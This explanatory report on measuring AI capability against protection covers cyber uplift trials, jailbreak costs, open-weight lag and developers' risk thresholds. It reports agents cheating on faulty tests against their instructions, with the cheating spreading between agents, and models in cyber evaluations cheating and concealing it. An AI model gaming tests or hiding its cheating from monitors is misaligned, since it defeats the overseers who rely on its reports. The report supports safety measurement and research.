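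The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the research organization RAND to test whether AI helps people without expert skills carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, about half of them with AI. Most of the differences between the two groups were too small to be statistically significant, though this result was out of date before it was published. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so AI may have helped mainly by getting them started.

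RAND published these findings in late May 2026. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's publicly available models from April could solve each of the same challenges in under an hour. Participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking and spent less than $20 in total.

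This second study was not a randomized trial. Its models were newer and worked as agents that could run commands themselves, whereas the trial's participants had used chatbots and carried out each step by hand, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Still, the study shows that the main obstacle in the trial, a novice's ability to follow advice, can disappear when the AI does the work. In biology someone still has to handle the cells, so the laboratory result may stay valid for longer.

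Trials could keep up with AI progress better by comparing models with one another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Repeating this trial with every new model would measure each small gain in capability, even after working without AI had become too unusual to serve as a comparison.

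### Attackers against defenders

The systems in RAND's challenges had no active defenses, and neither do the simulated networks on which AISI tests new models. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a difference of about two percentage points in the success rate at each step would account for that gap. Mythos Preview completed a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautioned that these results don't show how the models would perform against a company that was defending itself.

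*Cybersecurity AI* (October 2025) describes 23 contests in which AI agents tried to break into their opponents' systems while protecting their own. Agents fixed a weakness 54 percent of the time and broke in 28 percent of the time. But a fix is of little use if it shuts down the service it protects. When the researchers counted only fixes that kept the service running, the defenders' success rate fell to 24 percent. When they also required defenders to keep out every intruder, it fell to 15 percent. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28 percent, though with so few contests, a real advantage for either side could have gone unnoticed.

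Most companies need the stricter standard, because customers expect the service to work and one intruder can do a lot of damage. The experiment therefore gives no reason to assume that AI favors defense by default. It tested agents from 2025, so the balance between attack and defense may have shifted since.

Evidence from less controlled settings is also mixed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour hacking competition with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human teams. About 73 percent of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits RAND's tentative finding that novices gain most. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, and the more skilled or motivated ones may have been more likely to do so. On the defensive side,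 AISI used frontier models to find misconfigurations in its own cloud systems, and the methods that involved more human effort gave more useful results.

AISI could act on what it found because it has skilled staff and controls its own systems. A small hospital with old software may have neither the staff nor the permission to change it. Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. Even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally on average, organizations that are slow to patch could lose most of their safety margin.

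### Cheating that spreads between agents

Uplift trials test what AI does for people, but companies also run large groups of AI agents that read and build on one another's work. An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

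Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code designed only to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Among these agents, 4 percent cheated when the file contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat.

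Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, a more recent model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating doesn't inevitably spread this way.

The agents might have copied a cheat because it showed them how to pass, or because its acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed. Vaid found evidence for both. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. Telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, without showing them a cheat, raised it from 4 to 30 out of 68. That statement also explains why a third of the agents in the first team experiment cheated before seeing any teammate's work.

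Catching a cheat didn't fully undo its influence. When a note in the file said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68 percent of agents still copied it, compared with 96 percent without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who saw the rejected cheats went on to cheat. A reviewer that blocks nearly all cheats therefore removes only some of the danger if other agents can still read them, though many companies would count it as a success.

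Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. He planted one agent that cheated in every round, and the system labeled nothing as accepted. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents that cheated was 12 percent after three rounds. Warnings worked much less well in teams where the system had already accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents in those teams cheated despite a warning.

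Not every group of agents may behave this way. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, though, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't seen one. The rate fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, so clearing an agent's memory between tasks may be an easy protection.

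Even so, the experiments show how deployment at scale can create risks that tests of single agents miss. Suppose one agent in a thousand cheats without prompting from others. A developer who tested 100 agents separately would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no cheating. A company that ran 10,000 of them would have ten that cheated, on average, and if the agents shared their work, each one's cheating could spread. The test and the deployment would differ only in the number of agents and the connections between them. Copying also makes agents less useful as checks on one another, because a group that shares a mistake is unlikely to report it.

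### Whether people stop checking

Companies often rely on a person to catch what automated checks miss. Psychologists who study aviation have long doubted that people can do this well when the machine rarely fails. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system watched for engine faults. The volunteers missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They had little trouble when monitoring was their only task, so divided attention seems to have been part of the cause.

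*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that found this complacency in experts as well as novices, and that training did little to prevent it. The paper also repeats Lisanne Bainbridge's point from four decades ago that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice people get at taking over from it, and the harder the cases are when they must. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) similarly concludes that people tend to become less aware of what automation is doing as it becomes more robust.

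Programmers who supervise AI agents show similar habits. According to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. But the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments had arranged to pass the test. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people in a live hacking contest and found that teams gave the AI larger pieces of work and more freedom as the contest progressed. That may have been a sensible response to seeing the AI do well, but it meant that people saw less of the work.

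Less careful supervision can cancel much of the benefit of a more reliable AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions and a reviewer catches 90 percent of them, so 10 get through. A new model makes only 10 errors in 10,000 actions, but the reviewer has become less careful and catches only 30 percent, so 7 get through. If the company also uses the new model for ten times as many actions because it is more reliable, 70 errors get through. Nobody has established how quickly reviewers' attention declines as AI agents improve.

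*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how the quality of supervision changes during ongoing work with AI. Someone can keep reading and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention, so a record of approvals wouldn't reveal a decline in supervision. A company could check for one by planting errors in an agent's work and tracking what share its reviewers catch with each new model.

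## Trends in capability and in protection

Finding out whether the safety margin is shrinking requires measuring both danger and protection repeatedly, in the same way each time. Experiments mostly measure a single moment. Regularly planting errors in agents' work and tracking how many are caught would give a company one of the few direct measurements of protection over time.

### What a useful indicator needs

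An indicator of the safety margin has to measure both capability and protection. A rising capability score doesn't show whether protections are weakening, just as traffic counts on the Fern Hollow Bridge would not have shown that its legs were corroding.

Capability and protection are easiest to compare when they are measured in the same unit. Suppose a new ability to find software flaws takes 6 months to spread from one company's closed model to open-weight models, and hospitals take 9 months to repair the flaws it can find. The hospitals are then exposed for 3 months. If the ability took 10 months to spread, they would finish the repairs a month before it did. Subtracting makes sense here because both figures are in months, but it does not make sense for capability and control in Sienicki and Sienicki's equation.

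A useful indicator also changes before serious harm occurs and is hard to manipulate. Death counts measure harm well but rise too late to serve as a warning. A company can raise a test score by training its model on similar problems, or keep an incident count low by not reporting incidents. No current indicator does well on all of these criteria.

### The capability index

The broadest measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests, or benchmarks. Its statistical model assumes, roughly, that an AI's score on a benchmark is

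$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the AI's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known results. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the two tests.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found one in the index and some of the others. One of the four covers only mathematics, and another mainly software.

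The record was 162 in June 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174, according to Globaia's display of Epoch AI's data. Based on the trend, the expected record for mid-November was 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval of about 164 to 174. The new record is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend line. A single model like this is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

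### Task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures capability in a more intuitive unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. METR runs an AI agent six times on each of its tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

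On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figure above doesn't mean that GPT-5 could work unattended for two hours or do half of any two-hour task. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The test is now too easy for the best models. In May 2026, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has few long ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took 8 hours or more, and it had timed people on just 5 of those 31. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely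 noisy" and points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* says that an earlier version of the measure relied on about 14 tasks for its readings around two hours, and that most tasks of that length were hacking exercises and machine-learning problems. Public descriptions of these tasks would make it easy to train a model on similar ones. The essay doesn't accuse companies of doing this to raise their scores, but they have commercial reasons to train for these skills, which could make the measure rise faster than general ability.

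AISI applies the same method to hacking. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It has also found that letting agents use more compute during a test changes how capable they look and how fast the frontier seems to move, so part of any trend can come from how much compute testers allow.

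### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI helps to build its successors, capability could grow faster than past trends suggest. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less time (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

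METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. People's growing reliance on AI has made its effect harder to measure.

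Surveys avoid this problem but have others. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, between February and April, how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work produced, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can overstate the benefit because people use AI for extras, such as an interactive chart, that they would otherwise have skipped.

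On one of the questions about value, the median respondent put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later. These figures are probably too high. In METR's first trial, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates in the survey. METR also examined the seven people who claimed the largest gains. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

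Even accurate figures for individual workers would not show how much faster AI research as a whole is moving. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.5 times as fast. Experiments also need compute, and writing code faster doesn't produce more of it. The evidence makes some acceleration likely by early 2026, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether safety research has sped up by the same amount, which matters just as much for the safety margin.

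### How hard it is to defeat safeguards

Protection has improved most clearly in the safeguards that stop people from misusing a company's model. AISI's testers measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They tested two leading models, released six months apart, on biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took them 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second. The companies had added layers of protection, including systems that monitor conversations as they happen.

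AISI has nonetheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It also found much less improvement for other kinds of misuse, for some companies' models, and for open-weight models. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

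Attackers' tools improve too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes an expert a day's work to defeat can become easy to defeat once someone automates the work, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures protection by how much an attacker using the nonprofit's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was under $300. The true costs could be lower, because FAR.AI tested only known types of attack and did not use all of those. It thinks a skilled attacker would find many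 more ways to bypass the models' safeguards.

An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. On Epoch AI's index, the two poorly protected models scored about 154, and the two well-protected ones scored 161 and 162. With scores rising 14 points a year, strong safeguards on the best models delayed an attacker by roughly six months, assuming the index is a fair guide to the abilities an attacker needs.

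However, FAR.AI found that defenses already in use at other companies would fix every weakness it discovered. The companies with weaker models could close much of the gap without new research.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a draft of a shared scale for rating jailbreaks in November 2026 and is taking comments until December 21, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale rates a jailbreak mainly by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, so the same jailbreak will get a lower rating as those tools improve. That is reasonable for deciding which flaw to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor indicator of the safety margin, because ratings could fall year after year as the other tools become more dangerous.

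### How long society has before dangerous abilities spread

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Its length depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

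Other estimates of the delay range from 5 to 8 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in overall ability, while AISI put the same model 5 months behind on individual hacking tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a delay of 6 to 7 months for hacking.

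Epoch AI has found an average delay of 4 months on its general index since January 2026, compared with 3 months in an earlier estimate. By that measure, the delay has not shrunk. Epoch AI also gives the recent gap as 8 points, which would take about 7 months to cover at 14 points a year, so the estimate depends heavily on how one converts a difference in ability into time. The evidence better supports a delay of roughly 3 to 8 months than any claim about whether the delay is shrinking.

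In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models followed 4 to 7 months later, they would match those abilities between August and November 2026, which would leave little time to prepare. AISI warns that it can't predict from its earlier results whether open-weight models would make such a large jump in that time.

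Cost falls along with the delay. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker who switched to DeepSeek's open model could make about 45 attempts for the price of one with Claude, and nobody could ban the attacker's account or withdraw the model.

Some protection may remain after a model's weights are released. AISI reported in October that removing dangerous material from the training data worked well for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, though further training might undo the protection.

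To know whether the buffer is long enough, researchers would also have to track how long defenders need. They could do this by regularly measuring how many months hospitals, banks and utilities take to fix serious flaws.

### Whether people can still test and watch the models

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model's task length. Epoch AI's data include 12 models released in July 2026, and testing them one after another would have taken METR at least three to six months. METR doesn't try to test every new model, and its May update listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models for which it had no figure.

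Testers also need access to new models. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The following month, the UK's AI minister said AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The number of days outside testers get before a release would be a simple indicator of access if companies published it for every model.

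Safety problems can interrupt testing too. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after agents in one of them took action against real people. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around October 1, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The new tests should be safer, but AISI had fewer results during the pause.

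People can also monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a valuable but possibly fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. For instance, a model could do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts to study this and other threats to oversight. It found that most current methods still work well but rely on features of today's models that are likely to disappear. AISI's summary of the findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, mentions more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because few people track it.

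Protection already has gaps. When AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, it found that every model it examined had tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

Readability is hard to quantify because, as OpenAI notes, it depends on the monitor as well as the model being monitored. If a better monitor coincided with a less readable model, the score could stay the same. Testing every new model with both the same old monitor and the latest one would separate the two effects.

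Spending on safety is even harder to track. AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI do what people intend, had raised £27 million by February 2026 and funded 60 projects. There appears to be no regular, comparable record of what the companies spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. Some of that compute goes to safety research, but outsiders don't know how much. This is a serious gap in the data because the share of compute devoted to safety greatly affected the result in Gan's model.

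### What people hand over to AI

AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* examined 177,000 publicly available tools that connect AI agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents take action, such as running code or controlling a computer, rose from 24 to 65 percent of monthly downloads. The number of tool packages that can make payments grew from 46 to more than 1,200 in the year to January 2026. Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Tools for software and IT work made up 90 percent of them.

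The number of agents that can run at once is growing too. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If all that capacity were in use and each agent made half as many mistakes as before, there would still be 2.3 times as many mistakes in total.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* studied how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work without human input nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to more than 45. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching its work and stepping in when necessary, which could be better supervision than approving every step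 out of habit.

People also let AI influence personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but conversations with some potential for such distortion became more common over time, and users tended to rate them more highly. If companies train their models to get good ratings, they could unintentionally make the problem worse.

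People's skills may fade once they rely on AI. In their 2025 paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and 22.4 percent after. The study was not randomized, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The result is still a warning for any plan that relies on people to take over when AI fails.

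Counts of AI incidents are rising quickly but are hard to interpret. Stanford University's *AI Index* recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, using a public database that relies heavily on news stories. The number depends on how many failures occur, how many people use AI, and how interested journalists are. The count for a given year can also change later. The 2024 edition counted 123 incidents for 2023, but the growth rate in the next edition implies 149, presumably because people had added older cases. Rules that require companies to report incidents could make the count jump even if safety improved.

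### The indicators side by side

| Indicator | Latest value | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 (November 2026) | Up about 14 points a year | Points have no fixed relation to danger |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Near the 16-hour limit of the test | Up | Too few long tasks |
| AI's effect on technical work | 1.4 to 2 times the value (early 2026) | Up | People tend to overestimate it |
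| Expert time to defeat the best biological safeguards | More than 7 hours (2025) | Up from 10 minutes | Compares only two models |
| Cost to defeat safeguards | $58 to more than $14,000 (July 2026) | No earlier figures | Covers only known types of attack |
| Open-weight delay in hacking | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | Down from 6 to 10 months | Other methods give different trends |
| Time METR needs to test a model | 1 to 2 weeks | No published trend | Doesn't reveal how much time testers get |
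| Readability of AI reasoning | Still useful for oversight | Likely to decline | No agreed score |
| Safety spending | £27 million in one fund (February 2026) | Unknown | Omits most company spending |
| Share of agent tools that take action | 65 percent of downloads (early 2026) | Up from 24 percent | A download may never lead to use |
| Doctors' detection rate without AI | 22.4 percent of patients | Down from 28.4 percent | One procedure in one country |
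| Reported AI incidents | 362 (2025) | Up from 233 | Depends on use and news coverage |

Nearly all the capability and deployment figures indicate more danger, while the protection figures are mixed. Safeguards on the best closed models have become much stronger, but they cover only some routes to harm, and an attacker can avoid them by using another model.

### Why index points are not probabilities

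The capability index cannot be converted into a hazard rate, so there is no way to calculate how much another 14 points would increase the chance of catastrophe. For chess ratings, the Elo formula gives the expected results of games, and it can be checked against millions of them. Epoch AI's index has a similar formula, but it gives an expected score on a benchmark. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so there is no data for extending the formula to catastrophes.

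The size of a point is also a convention. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had given GPT-5 a score of 170 instead, the measured rise in capability would be 28 points a year for the same models.

The record so far is consistent with very different assumptions about how fast danger grows with capability. As an invented example, suppose the hazard rate is now 0.01 percent a month. If it doubles with every 14-point gain in capability, it will double each year and reach 0.08 percent a month in three years. If it doubles with every 3.5-point gain, it will grow 16-fold each year and reach 41 percent a month in three years. In both cases, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is below 1 percent.

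The hazard also depends on things the index doesn't measure. A model with a score of 154 that anyone can jailbreak for $58 may be more dangerous than a model with a score of 162 and strong safeguards. Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem because they are tied to specific dangerous abilities, but someone still has to decide how much protection each ability requires.

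## Risk thresholds set by developers and regulators

For now, AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds, which they publish as if-then commitments. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the general form: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get it to do so before going ahead.

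A company that uses such thresholds only has to find out whether a model has a particular ability, rather than estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but testing for the ability directly is still expensive. Karnofsky uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests a company could run in practice. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon, much as in the laboratory trial in Cambridge. Companies have mostly used cheaper tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test would almost certainly fail the hard one, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. As models improve and pass the easy tests, a company can no longer use those tests to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

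### Buffers

A company needs a buffer before each threshold because it tests only periodically, its tests can miss some of a model's abilities, and the model can improve before the next test. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Training a model with three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

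With a sixfold buffer, the alarm goes off at one sixth of the dangerous level. If the company tests again after every fourfold increase, a model just below the alarm can reach two thirds of the dangerous level before the next test. But if the testers elicit so little of the model's ability that it performs like one with half its effective compute, a model that appears to be just below the alarm is already at a third of the dangerous level. A fourfold increase can then take it past that level before the next test.

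Faster progress also uses up a buffer sooner. If effective compute grows ninefold per year, it triples in six months, which is within a sixfold buffer. If progress is twice as fast, the same ninefold growth takes only six months and exceeds the buffer.

Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and that one round finished three days late. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one led to rushed work. It said it could not confidently predict how large a buffer should be, and replaced the figure with informal estimates of how models would improve. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capability was rising smoothly.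 That may have been right at the time, but engineers who can't calculate a load precisely normally choose a larger factor of safety.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has never relied on a single published number in this way. When it introduced its framework in May 2024, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold (Google DeepMind, 2024). It later added that it applies some protections before that point (Google DeepMind, 2025).

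The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin that covers several problems at once, and the allowances for them multiply. If later improvements could double a model's effective compute and weak testing could hide another doubling, the company has to set its warning threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level, and lower still to allow for failed safeguards. The code doesn't specify the margin's size, so each company has to choose one under the same uncertainty that led Anthropic to abandon its figure.

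### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing such a model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

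Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to less than earlier versions did. Those versions required Anthropic to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. For each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't significantly increase the chance of catastrophic harm.

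Anthropic's four thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems trusted with enough access to commit sabotage, and automated research. None specifically covers hacking, so a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking without crossing any of them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protection. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company now requires a review of the safety argument before release and, at some levels, before large-scale internal use. In April 2026, it added a new type of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of that update, calls it an improvement but criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment with limited outside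 accountability. The same criticism largely applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders make the final decisions about their own models.

### Limits on risk itself

A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk its author considers acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies also set risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap is also a risk threshold.

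Suppose a government will accept at most a 0.1 percent chance per year that AI causes a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. If 20 groups attempt an attack each year, AI can add no more than 5 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model without safeguards would add that much. If safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from getting any help, the model could add ten times as much to each of the other two groups' chances without exceeding the government's limit.

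This calculation shows how ability, safeguards and the number of attackers together determine the risk. But if 200 groups try instead of 20, the model can add only a tenth as much risk per group, and nobody knows the true number of groups. Koessler and colleagues also worry that strict limits would encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable.

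Governments have so far left companies a lot of freedom in how they define risk thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could base these on capability, estimated risk or other factors.

### How the companies' judgments have changed

The companies have made announcements since 2023 for different reasons. Sometimes a model had demonstrated a new ability, sometimes a company had only become less sure that a model lacked one, and sometimes the company had changed the threshold.

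| Date | Company | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes its first policy | Starting point |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Starts tracking four risks, including persuasion | Starting point |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes its first framework | Starting point |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Drops the sixfold buffer and an automatic trigger for AI that can copy itself | Definition |
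| April 2025 | OpenAI | Judges its models too weak to pose severe risks and stops tracking persuasion | Definition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Activates stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Confidence |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Prepares for models near the High level in biology | Ability |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Releases the first model it treats as High in hacking | Ability or confidence |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Finds it harder to rule out automated AI research, then rewrites its policy | Confidence, then definition |
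| May 2026 | OpenAI | Adds harmful manipulation to a new framework | Definition |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Revises its threshold for automated research | Definition |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Confidence |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Concludes that Astra is Critical and releases it | Ability |
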